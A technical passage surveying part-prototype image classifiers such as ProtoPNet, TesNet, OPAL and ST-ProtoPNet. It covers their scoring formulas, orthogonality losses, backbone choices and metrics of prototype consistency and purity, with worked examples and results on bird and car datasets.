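# Part-prototype networks on vision transformers and self-supervised backbones

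## How a part-prototype network classifies an image

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely regions of an image match learned examples of object parts, called prototypes. For a photograph of a bird, it might match one region with a prototype of a sparrow's head and another with a prototype of a sparrow's wing, then add the matches up into a score for "sparrow". Each prototype is a vector, a list of numbers that represents one object part, and the network compares it with the vectors that describe regions of the image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first network of this kind, ProtoPNet.

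Most methods for explaining an image classifier fit an explanation to its output after training, and that explanation may not match what the classifier computed. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing it with prototypes, so a person can in principle read the decision off the matches (this head looks like that head), provided that the prototypes do stand for heads and wings.

The vectors come from a backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet used convolutional backbones. Researchers have since applied much the same scoring to features from vision transformers and from self-supervised backbones, which learn from images without labels. The newer backbones could improve the prototypes, or only the classifier's accuracy.

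### From feature grid to class scores

ProtoPNet takes a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone, followed by two small extra layers, reduces the photograph to a 7 by 7 grid, and each of the 49 cells holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000.

For each prototype $p$ the network takes the squared distance to every cell $z$ and turns it into a similarity:

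$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The similarity increases as the two vectors get closer, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite when they coincide. For each prototype, the network keeps only the largest value in the map of 49 similarities, so a prototype counts as present if any region of the image matches it. A final linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 maxima.

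Chen and colleagues traced these steps for an image of a clay-coloured sparrow. The image's best match with a head prototype of its own species scored 3.954, and its best match with a head prototype of the similar Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. In an image of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against the species' head prototype, and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype.

To show where a prototype matches an image, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top five per cent of values. If the image is divided evenly, each cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth heat maps in these papers are interpolated from 49 numbers.

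A toy case with three patches, two classes and one prototype per class shows the arithmetic. Each feature vector has two numbers, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and the prototypes are (0.9, 0.1) for class A and (0.6, 0.5) for class B.

| Patch | Feature vector | Squared distance to A | Similarity to A | Squared distance to B | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 3.92 | 0.18 | 1.83 |
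| Wing | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| Leaves | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.21 |

Prototype A has its maximum, 3.92, on the head, and prototype B has its maximum, 2.48, on the wing. ProtoPNet begins training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With these weights, class A scores 3.92 − 0.5 × 2.48 = 2.68 and class B scores 2.48 − 0.5 × 3.92 = 0.52, so the network predicts A with a probability of about 90 per cent. The leaves don't affect the result because neither prototype has its maximum there.

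### Training and projection

Training uses class labels only. Nobody marks heads or wings. In the first stage the network adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together so as to reduce the ordinary classification error plus two further terms, a cluster cost and a separation cost, each with its own weight. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of the correct class, these are

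$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z\in x_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z\in x_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2 .$$

The cluster cost falls when at least one patch of each image is close to a prototype of the image's class. The separation cost falls when every patch is far from the prototypes of other classes. If the toy image belongs to class A, it contributes 0.01 to the cluster cost and −0.08 to the separation cost.

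The minima in these costs matter for much of the later work, because one patch near one prototype is enough to satisfy the cluster cost for an image. The other nine prototypes of the class can therefore duplicate the first. Neither cost requires the nearest patch to show the same part in every image.

The second stage is projection. A trained prototype is a point in feature space that need not correspond to anything one could look at, so the procedure replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class:

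$$p_j\leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert ,$$

where $Z_j$ holds all the patches of that class's training images. If the toy image were the only training image of class A, prototype A would move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.2), and one could from then on display it as that bird's head. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection leaves the prediction unchanged for an image that the network classified correctly by a wide enough margin. The main condition is that projection moves the prototypes only a little.

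A third stage retrains only the last layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero. With those weights at zero, the toy scores become 3.92 for A and 2.48 for B, and the explanation no longer includes reasoning of the form "A, because it does not look like B".

Several later networks keep this scheme but change the formula. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) replaces the distance with an inner product and lets each prototype add only to the score of its own class. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also scores each class from its own prototypes, using a weighted average of similarities such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both still take the maximum over positions.

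### What the backbone supplies

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image in successive layers. Its output is a grid that keeps the image's layout, so the top-left cell corresponds to the top left of the image. But each layer widens the area that can influence a cell, and in a deep network that area may reach far beyond the 32 by 32 pixels the cell nominally covers. The link between a cell and its place in the image was therefore in doubt even before transformers were used. Huang and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between positions in a shallow layer with the pattern in a deep one. For ProtoPNet-style training on the convolutional network ResNet-34, the two patterns agreed by only 12.4 per cent on their measure. Adding a loss that ties deep layers to shallow ones raised this to 70.8 per cent. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) describes a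 more drastic remedy, which is to make the network shallower so that its prototypes refer to actual object parts.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a patch token. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses patches of 16 or 8 pixels a side. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens (a 14 by 14 grid) with 16-pixel patches and 784 with 8-pixel patches. The network adds one more vector, the class token, to gather information about the whole image. All the tokens then pass through a stack of self-attention layers, where each token receives a weighted mixture of all the other tokens. The weights depend on how well the tokens match.

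Prototypes benefit because the grid is finer than ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 and the patch tokens can be laid out in rows and columns and scored exactly as before, as Zhu and colleagues do. The drawback is that a patch token can take in information from the far corner of the image in the first layer, which takes many layers in a convolutional network.

Self-supervised pretraining trains the backbone without labels. DINO, a method from Caron and colleagues, uses two identically designed networks, a student and a teacher. It takes two large crops and several small ones from each image. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. DINO centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent the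 networks from agreeing trivially by giving the same output for every image. Many recent prototype papers use DINOv2 as the backbone. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes it as DINO with further extensions and a large curated collection of training images.

Two findings suggest that such features could suit a prototype network. Caron and colleagues found that the attention of DINO's class token traces the outlines of objects much more clearly than in transformers trained with labels. They also classified ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by looking up the nearest stored examples in DINO's feature space, and got 78.3 per cent right with a small transformer and no further training. A prototype network works much like this lookup, so it should also benefit from a feature space that places similar things close together, perhaps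 even with a frozen backbone, whose weights stay fixed while the prototypes train. But the lookup compared whole images, and DINO's loss applies to the class token, with no term for individual patch tokens. Patches that show the same part, such as a beak, may therefore not be close together in feature space, even if similar images are.

### Birds and cars

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collections of photographs. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Caltech publishes it with one bounding box, 312 yes-or-no attributes and the locations of 15 body parts for each image. The usual split, which TensorFlow distributes, has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 29 test images per species. Stanford Cars has 16,185 images of 196 car models and no part locations. Accuracy can be measured on both datasets, but scores that depend on part locations can be measured only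 on CUB, so Huang and colleagues built their benchmark mainly on CUB.

Two details of the bird data affect any comparison of accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained mostly on images cropped to the bounding box. When they used full images instead, three of their networks lost between four and six percentage points, which is as much as many papers report gaining from a new method. Caltech also warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have processed some of the test images. Pretraining without labels, as in DINO, still exposes the backbone to any shared images, though not to their labels.

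### Accuracy, locality and semantic coherence

A new backbone could improve a part-prototype network's accuracy, locality or semantic coherence. Accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. Locality is how much a prototype's score depends on the image region shown as its match. Semantic coherence is how consistently a prototype matches the same object part in different images.

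A prototype can be coherent without being local. For example, it might always display the bird's head, even though self-attention has mixed the wing's colour into the head's patch token. A prototype can also be local without being coherent, if it responds only to the region it displays but that region is a head in one photograph and a foot in the next. The classifier can still label the image correctly in both cases.

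*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) describes how incoherent prototypes can arise, using clip art relabelled so that one class consisted of pictures containing a sun or a dog. A network whose losses pull all the images of a class towards the same prototypes may learn a single prototype for both sun and dog. It would classify perfectly even though nobody would call the two alike.

Huang and colleagues found that, across several prototype networks on convolutional backbones, the more accurate networks generally also had more coherent prototypes, which is some evidence for using accuracy as a proxy for coherence. They argue that this is to be expected, because a network that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. Their argument depends on mismatched parts carrying no useful information about the class, which seems doubtful when the features are powerful. When Zhu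 and colleagues trained the original ProtoPNet design on DINOv2 with five prototypes per class, it classified 88 per cent of the test birds correctly, but only about one prototype in a hundred consistently matched the same part.

Measuring locality requires altering the image outside the displayed region and checking whether the score changes. The four metrics commonly used to evaluate prototypes instead compare the location of a prototype's maximum with annotated parts or with the locations of other prototypes, so they do not measure locality.

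### Consistency and stability

Huang and colleagues' consistency score is the share of prototypes that fall on the same annotated part across test images. For a given prototype and image, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where the enlarged similarity map peaks, and note which of the 15 bird parts lie inside it. They repeat this for all test images of the prototype's class. Let $a_{j,i}$ be the fraction of those images in which part $i$ lies in the box of prototype $j$. The prototype counts as consistent if some part reaches 0.8, and for $M$ prototypes

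$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\{\max_i a_{j,i}\ge 0.8\}.$$

With 30 test images, the same part must appear in at least 24 boxes. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo reached 0.97 on the head. Another for the same species failed because its boxes varied between wing, belly and feet. The original ProtoPNet scored only 15.1 to 31.6 per cent on five convolutional backbones, which cast doubt on earlier work that had mostly relied on hand-picked pictures.

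The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image, enough to include a small bird's eye, beak and throat at once, so "the same part" may mean only "somewhere around the head". The threshold also hides differences of degree, since 0.80 counts in full and 0.79 doesn't count at all. Ten identical head prototypes would score 100 per cent. The box also marks the peak of the map without any check on which pixels produced that peak, so a prototype can be perfectly consistent yet have no locality.

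The stability score is the share of cases in which a prototype stays on the same part when slight noise is added. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, describe the finding that prompted such tests: image compression or noise too faint for people to notice drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Write $o_j(x)$ for the list of 15 zeros and ones that records which parts lie in the box of prototype $j$ on image $x$. With $I_j$ for the test images of the prototype's class and $\xi$ for random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2,

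$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb 1\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}.$$

Huang and colleagues also ran a version with noise designed to disturb the maps, and report results in line with the random kind.

The formula counts a prototype as stable if it peaks on the sky before the noise and on a different bit of sky after it, because its list is all zeros both times. This may well happen in practice. Zhu and colleagues' ProtoPNet on DINOv2 had a stability of 63.8 per cent but a consistency of 1.3 per cent, and in the examples they display, its strongest responses lie mostly outside the bird. A high stability score therefore means little without the consistency score.

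Both scores need part annotations, which few datasets have. *Tell me why* (2025) applies the scores to FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with exact part annotations. This avoids the shortage of annotated data but limits the test to artificial birds.

### Distinctiveness and purity

Ten copies of one head prototype pass the consistency test, and Zhu and colleagues introduced the distinctiveness score to catch them. It is one minus the average overlap between the regions picked out by a class's prototypes. On each test image they draw a fixed-size box around the peak of each of the $K$ prototypes of the correct class. For every pair of boxes they divide the shared area by the total area that the two cover together, which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. With $R_k(x)$ for the box of prototype $k$ on image $x$, and $X$ for the test set,

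$$\text{Dis}=1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}\big(R_k(x),R_l(x)\big).$$

If two of three prototypes coincide and the third lies elsewhere, one of the three pairs overlaps fully and the image's score is 0.67. The score depends on the box size, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same box size.

Prototypes scattered over sky, branch and water would score well on this measure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and add a comprehensiveness score, which measures how closely the combined regions of a class's prototypes match the outline of the object. Neither score measures whether a prototype marks the same part in every photograph. Three prototypes can cover the head, wing and tail each time but swap parts between photographs, and still score well on both.

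Prototype purity, from the PIP-Net paper, is similar to consistency. Nauta and colleagues take the ten images in which a prototype scores highest, cut out a 32 by 32 pixel patch around each match, and count how often the centre of the same annotated part lies inside. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024), a study of prototypes arranged along the evolutionary tree, explains the calculation. A part whose centre lies in eight of the ten patches scores 0.8, and the prototype's purity is the highest score among the parts. As a small check on the measure, the prototypes that the study's method masked out by a separate criterion had a mean purity of 0.29, compared with 0.77 for those it kept.

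Purity is stricter than consistency about location, because its patch has a fifth of the area of the consistency box. But it is much laxer about how many images it checks, because it takes only the ten best matches. A prototype that lands on the beak in its top ten images and on anything in the rest has a purity of 1 and may still fail the consistency test.

Prototypes that people might find clear can also score low on purity. Nauta and colleagues mention one for "anything bright blue", which belongs to no single body part. Nauta and Seifert add that one could check the reverse, whether all patches showing a given part match the same prototype. Ordinary purity does not measure this, so two prototypes for the same beak can both be pure.

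Purity figures are also hard to compare between papers. For PIP-Net on the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt, Nauta and colleagues report 0.92 on the training images and 0.93 on the test images. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports 0.84 for the same combination at the same accuracy. It also introduces a way to split a prototype that mixes two parts, such as a head and a wing. Splitting ten such prototypes raised the average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, a smaller difference than the one between the two papers' figures for the original network.

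### Known weaknesses

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and listed the open problems. Many networks learn redundant prototypes, and some learn prototypes of the background. A match does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. People often see no likeness where the network computes a high similarity. In one example, the prototype network ProtoTree gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to a person. The displayed region can differ from the region that drives the score. Training the same network twice can yield different prototypes. The review also found no agreement on how to evaluate such explanations, and too few datasets with annotated parts to evaluate them on.

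A better backbone might narrow the gap between computed and human similarity, since that gap lies in the feature vectors. It could improve or worsen the match between the displayed region and the score, depending on how far the backbone mixes information across the image. Redundancy, however, arises because a single prototype per class can satisfy the cluster cost, and new features don't change that cost.

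## Orthogonality losses that keep prototypes apart

ProtoPNet often learns several prototypes of the same part, which makes its explanations repetitive. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces TesNet, a network designed to prevent this. In an example from the paper's supplementary material, ProtoPNet's three strongest prototypes for a photograph of a European goldfinch all match the bird's wing. Together they contribute 14.9 of the 33.2 points for the species, so nearly half of the score comes from one part.

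Duplicates may do little for accuracy either. *IAIA-BL* (2021) describes a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms. Four of its 15 prototypes were duplicates, and removing them lowered the area under the ROC curve by only 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the scores rank cases perfectly.

One way to keep prototypes from duplicating one another is to take each from a different training image, as the mammography network BRAIxProtoPNet++ does, according to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024). But prototypes from different images can still show the same part, such as a goldfinch's wing. TesNet instead uses an orthogonality loss, a training penalty that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another.

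### How TesNet scores an image

TesNet follows ProtoPNet's stages but replaces distance with a similarity based on direction. Each class has ten prototypes, which Wang and colleagues call basis vectors, and each prototype $b$ has length 1. The feature vectors in the image's grid $Z$ have 64 or 128 numbers each. A prototype's score is its largest inner product with any patch vector $p$:

$$s_b(Z)=\max_{p\in Z}\,p^\top b=\max_{p\in Z}\,\lVert p\rVert\cos\theta_{p,b},$$

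where $\theta_{p,b}$ is the angle between the two vectors. The score thus depends on the length of the patch vector as well as on the angle. During training, a compactness loss ignores the length and rewards only the cosine. For $n$ images with labels $y_i$ it is

$$L_{\text{compact}}=\frac1n\sum_i\;\min_{b\in B^{(y_i)}}\;\min_{p\in Z_i}\;-\frac{p^\top b}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

A separation loss does the reverse for the prototypes of other classes, and together with the compactness loss it forms $L_{\text{cs}}$. Like ProtoPNet's cluster cost, the compactness loss allows nine of the ten prototypes to be copies of the first.

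The orthogonality loss removes some of that freedom. Let $B^{(c)}$ be the matrix whose $M=10$ rows are the prototypes of class $c$. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix, a ten-by-ten table of the inner products between all pairs of prototypes. If the prototypes have length 1 and stand at right angles, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes it the identity matrix $I_M$. The loss adds up the squared deviations from that ideal:

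$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\lVert B^{(c)}B^{(c)\top}-I_M\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

Take a class with two prototypes of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. Their inner product is cos 60° = 0.5, so

$$BB^\top-I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. At 90 degrees the off-diagonal entries vanish and the penalty is zero. Two identical prototypes would incur a penalty of 2.

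If all ten prototypes for a species were identical, the penalty would be 90, but Wang and colleagues multiply it by 0.0001, so it would add only 0.009 to the total loss. The penalty therefore discourages duplicates without ruling them out. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) also applies it to the pieces inside each prototype, where it can work against semantic coherence.

### Class subspaces

The ten orthogonal prototypes of a class span a ten-dimensional subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the ten vectors. TesNet represents each class by its subspace and pushes the subspaces of different classes apart, using a distance from the geometry of the Grassmann manifold.

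Two perpendicular arrows in ordinary three-dimensional space span a plane through the origin. The Grassmann manifold for this case is the collection of all such planes, with each plane counted as a single point. In general, the manifold $G(M,D)$ has one point for every $M$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional space. The matrix $B^\top B$, which projects any vector onto the subspace, identifies the point, and the distance between two classes is

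$$d(B^{(1)},B^{(2)})=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big\lVert B^{(1)\top}B^{(1)}-B^{(2)\top}B^{(2)}\big\rVert_F .$$

Suppose class A's two prototypes span the floor of a room and class B's span one wall. The projection matrices have diagonals (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 1 in two entries, so the distance is $\sqrt2/\sqrt2=1$. Rotating A's prototypes within the floor doesn't change the distance, because they still span the same plane.

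The subspace loss is the negative sum of the distances over all pairs of classes, and training minimises the classification error $L_{\text{id}}$ together with the other terms:

$$L_{\text{ss}}=-\sum_{c_1<c_2}d(B^{(c_1)},B^{(c_2)}),\qquad L=L_{\text{id}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{orth}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{ss}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{cs}} .$$

Without the orthogonality loss, the subspace loss would reward duplicate prototypes. The distance between two classes with ten orthonormal prototypes each can't exceed $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, but if each class had ten identical prototypes, the same formula could reach 10. Because each prototype vector has 64 dimensions, at most six classes can have ten orthonormal prototypes each that are also perpendicular to those of the other classes. With 200 species, the loss can spread the subspaces out but can't make them all perpendicular to each other.

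After this stage, TesNet projects each prototype onto the patch from its class that has the largest inner product with it, $b_j\leftarrow\arg\max_{p\in P_c}p^\top b_j$, where $P_c$ holds all the patches of the class's training images. This step doesn't preserve the right angles between prototypes, because real patches needn't be perpendicular and two prototypes can be projected onto the same patch.

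### From orthogonal vectors to different parts

Orthogonal prototypes can still match the same part of an image. Wang and colleagues reason that such prototypes have no overlapping meaning, so that one can stand for the head, another for the leg and another for the tail. But suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image has a head patch (0.9, 0.8), a wing patch (0.5, 0.2) and a patch of leaves (0.1, 0.3). The inner products are the patches' coordinates, so both prototypes score highest on the head, at 0.9 and 0.8. The first might respond to the head's colour and the second to its shape. The explanation then shows the head twice, even though the orthogonality loss is zero.

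Scoring by cosine would separate the two peaks in this example, but not usefully, because the first prototype's peak would move to the wing (0.93) and the second's to the leaves (0.95).

The layers that feed the prototypes add to the problem because they train at the same time. They can learn features whose first and second coordinates always rise and fall together, so two perpendicular prototypes along those coordinates produce identical similarity maps.

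There is evidence that this kind of overlap occurs. Huang and colleagues included an orthogonality loss in their network, but when Zhu and colleagues displayed its four strongest similarity maps for sample birds, at least two of the four highlighted the same part. Zhu and colleagues found the same with the convolutional backbone DenseNet-161. For TesNet on DINOv2 with three prototypes per class, they measured a distinctiveness score of only 41 per cent.

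A stricter constraint might help. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that ordinary classification training draws all the features of a class towards a single average vector, an effect known as neural collapse, and that a soft penalty is too weak to resist it. Their network, AMP, keeps the prototypes of a class exactly perpendicular after every training step. (In mathematical terms, it optimises on the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns.)

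AMP still needs two more penalties, one that concentrates each prototype's heat map on a small area and one that reduces the overlap between heat maps. Jia and colleagues say these are needed because many different sets of perpendicular vectors span the same subspace, and the classification loss gives little advantage to a set that lines up with object parts.

On CUB with a ResNet-50 backbone, the full AMP network had an accuracy of 88.4 per cent and a consistency score of 76.8. Removing the exact orthogonality constraint lowered these to 85.2 and 65.0, while removing the overlap penalty lowered them by only 0.3 and 2.2 points. Strict orthogonality therefore seems to help semantic coherence. But the consistency score doesn't penalise duplicate prototypes, so we can't tell from these figures which component prevents them. A study with 50 participants offers more direct support, as AMP did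 better than ProtoPNet and TesNet on measures that included the diversity of the displayed parts.

Neural collapse would also limit what any orthogonality constraint can do. If every patch of a goldfinch converged to the same vector, perpendicular prototypes couldn't tell the wing from the head, so the backbone has to keep the parts distinguishable.

A network that must keep ten prototypes per class perpendicular may have to use some of them for background. AMP starts with ten per class but can switch off unneeded ones, and most CUB images end up activating three.

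### TesNet's results on convolutional backbones

Wang and colleagues tested the two losses by adding them one at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on cropped CUB images. "Plain" is the same backbone with an ordinary classifier, and "TesNet, neither" uses inner-product scoring with only the compactness and separation terms.

| Backbone | Plain | ProtoPNet | TesNet, neither | + orthogonality | + subspaces |
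|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 |

The orthogonality loss has little effect on accuracy. On CUB, it raises accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points on five backbones and lowers it by 1.3 on ResNet-152. On Stanford Cars, it lowers accuracy on three of the six backbones, by up to a point. The subspace loss adds more, an average of 1.6 points on CUB and 1.3 on Stanford Cars. This gain is surprising because the loss has a weight of only one ten-millionth. If the prototypes are orthonormal, the sum over all 19,900 pairs of species can change the total loss by at most about 0.006.

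The largest accuracy gain on CUB, about 2.5 points on average, is between ProtoPNet and the version of TesNet with neither loss. Much of this gain may come from the new similarity measure. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that prototype networks using cosine similarity, even with their initial settings, were more accurate than the best-tuned networks using Euclidean distance in all six experimental setups.

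Accuracy is a poor test of the orthogonality loss, since the loss is meant to make the prototypes differ. Cosine similarities in the supplementary material show that the prototypes are strongly correlated in ProtoPNet and nearly uncorrelated in TesNet. But TesNet's prototypes are already close to uncorrelated without the orthogonality loss, which only reduces the correlation further.

Huang and colleagues later measured TesNet's consistency on five convolutional backbones. TesNet scored 46.8 to 63.1 per cent, more than twice ProtoPNet's score on three backbones and at least 15 points higher on the other two. They also modified ProtoPNet with inner-product scoring, an orthogonality loss and new training settings, but no subspace loss, and this version scored 44.6 to 56.3 per cent. Most of the gain in consistency therefore does not require the subspace loss. The orthogonality loss's contribution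 is unclear because all three changes were made together.

### OPAL: fixed orthonormal prototypes

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes its prototypes in advance, so it needs no orthogonality loss. Each class has $m=5$ prototypes, so a network for 200 species has $K=1{,}000$. Prototype $k$ is a vector of 1,000 numbers with a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The prototypes of all classes are therefore perpendicular to one another, which would be impossible for 1,000 prototypes in TesNet's 64 dimensions.

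The backbone must still supply features that match the fixed prototypes. A learned layer converts the feature vector at each grid position $(u,v)$ into 1,000 channel values $G_k(u,v)$, one per prototype. In effect, this layer's weights are the templates that OPAL compares with the image, and nothing keeps them perpendicular. The fixed prototypes are the axes of the 1,000-channel space, which are always perpendicular, so they alone can't make two channels respond to different regions.

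For that, OPAL relies on competition. At every position, a softmax turns the channel values into shares that add up to one, and OPAL then takes each channel's largest share over all positions:

$$A_k(u,v)=\frac{e^{G_k(u,v)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{G_j(u,v)}},\qquad s_k=\max_{u,v}A_k(u,v).$$

PIP-Net uses a similar softmax, which pushes each patch to match at most one prototype. OPAL scales the 1,000 maxima to a unit-length vector $z$ and compares it with a fixed anchor for each class, $a_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_{c,j}$, where $p_{c,1},\dots,p_{c,5}$ are the class's prototypes. It predicts the class with the nearest anchor. It trains in a single stage, using only the classification loss.

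The anchor favours images that activate all five prototypes of a class. If all the evidence is in one prototype, the cosine between $z$ and the anchor is at most $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, compared with 1 when the evidence is spread evenly over all five. Carretero and colleagues' formulas allow one region to stand for several prototypes at once, contrary to their conclusion. For example, suppose the five prototypes of a class each take a fifth of the same position, and every other position spreads its shares evenly over all 1,000 channels. After rescaling, the cosine with the anchor is still about 0.998.

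In practice, the softmax keeps the peaks apart. Carretero and colleagues measured how much the peak positions of the correct class's five prototypes overlap, from 0 per cent (five different positions) to 100 per cent (a single position). With fixed orthonormal prototypes but no softmax, the overlap averaged 77.3 per cent on CUB and 78.7 per cent on Stanford Cars, or about two distinct positions. With the softmax, it fell to 1.7 and 1.4 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that orthogonality alone doesn't keep the peaks apart. However, the measure counts neighbouring cells as different positions, so five prototypes clustered on a bird's head could still score zero.

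The next table compares OPAL's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the plain backbones under the same training recipe.

| Backbone | CUB, plain | CUB, OPAL | Cars, plain | Cars, OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 85.1 |
| EfficientNet-V2 S | 78.3 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2 M | 79.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
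| EfficientNet-V2 L | 84.1 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 89.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 81.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 82.1 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 91.4 |

OPAL beats the plain backbone in all 18 comparisons. Across these and three more datasets (pets, dogs and flowers), it matches or beats the backbone in 39 of 45 cases. Its average gain is 2.9 points, and its largest loss is 1.0.

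Some of the gain probably reflects weak baselines. Wang and colleagues got 80.8 per cent on CUB from a plain ResNet-152, about the same as OPAL's 80.7 on that backbone. On Stanford Cars their plain ResNet-152 reached 92.8 per cent, well above OPAL's 85.1, although they cropped the cars and Carretero and colleagues didn't. The plain ConvNeXt models also get less accurate on both datasets from Tiny to Base, which suggests the shared training recipe didn't suit them.

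The accuracy gain doesn't depend on localised prototypes either. When Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax and replaced the maximum over positions with an average, accuracy on CUB fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent. Consistency and stability fell much further, from 50.5 to 40.3 and from 75.9 to 65.1 respectively.

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second among seven prototype networks on both stability and consistency. PIP-Net has the highest stability, 89.7, and LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to find the parts, has the highest consistency, 71.2. The comparison leaves out TesNet, whose consistency exceeded 62 per cent on both DenseNet backbones in Huang and colleagues' tests. It also mixes backbones, since the figures for ProtoPNet and two other networks match those that Huang and colleagues obtained with ResNet-152, which is older than ConvNeXt.

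All nine backbones are convolutional. Carretero and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work because OPAL depends on convolution tying a feature to its place in the image, and patch tokens would need a different form of competition.

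## Support and trivial prototypes

TesNet and OPAL deal with duplicate prototypes within a class, while ST-ProtoPNet changes the distance between prototypes of different classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ST-ProtoPNet in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*. They argue that ordinary training leaves prototypes too far from the boundary between classes, and they base their remedy on the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

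### The support vector analogy

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. In the simplest case, removing all the others would not move it. To classify a new example, the machine adds up the example's weighted similarities to the support vectors, much as a part-prototype network does with its prototypes.

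ProtoPNet's prototypes tend to lie deep inside their class, far from the boundary, because the cluster and separation costs are both lowest there. Wang and colleagues call prototypes trained this way trivial prototypes, and those near the boundary support prototypes. They expect trivial prototypes to capture features that are easy to learn and support prototypes to capture harder ones. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents, ordinary training put the prototypes far from the boundary, while the new training put them near it, where a support vector machine also found its support vectors.

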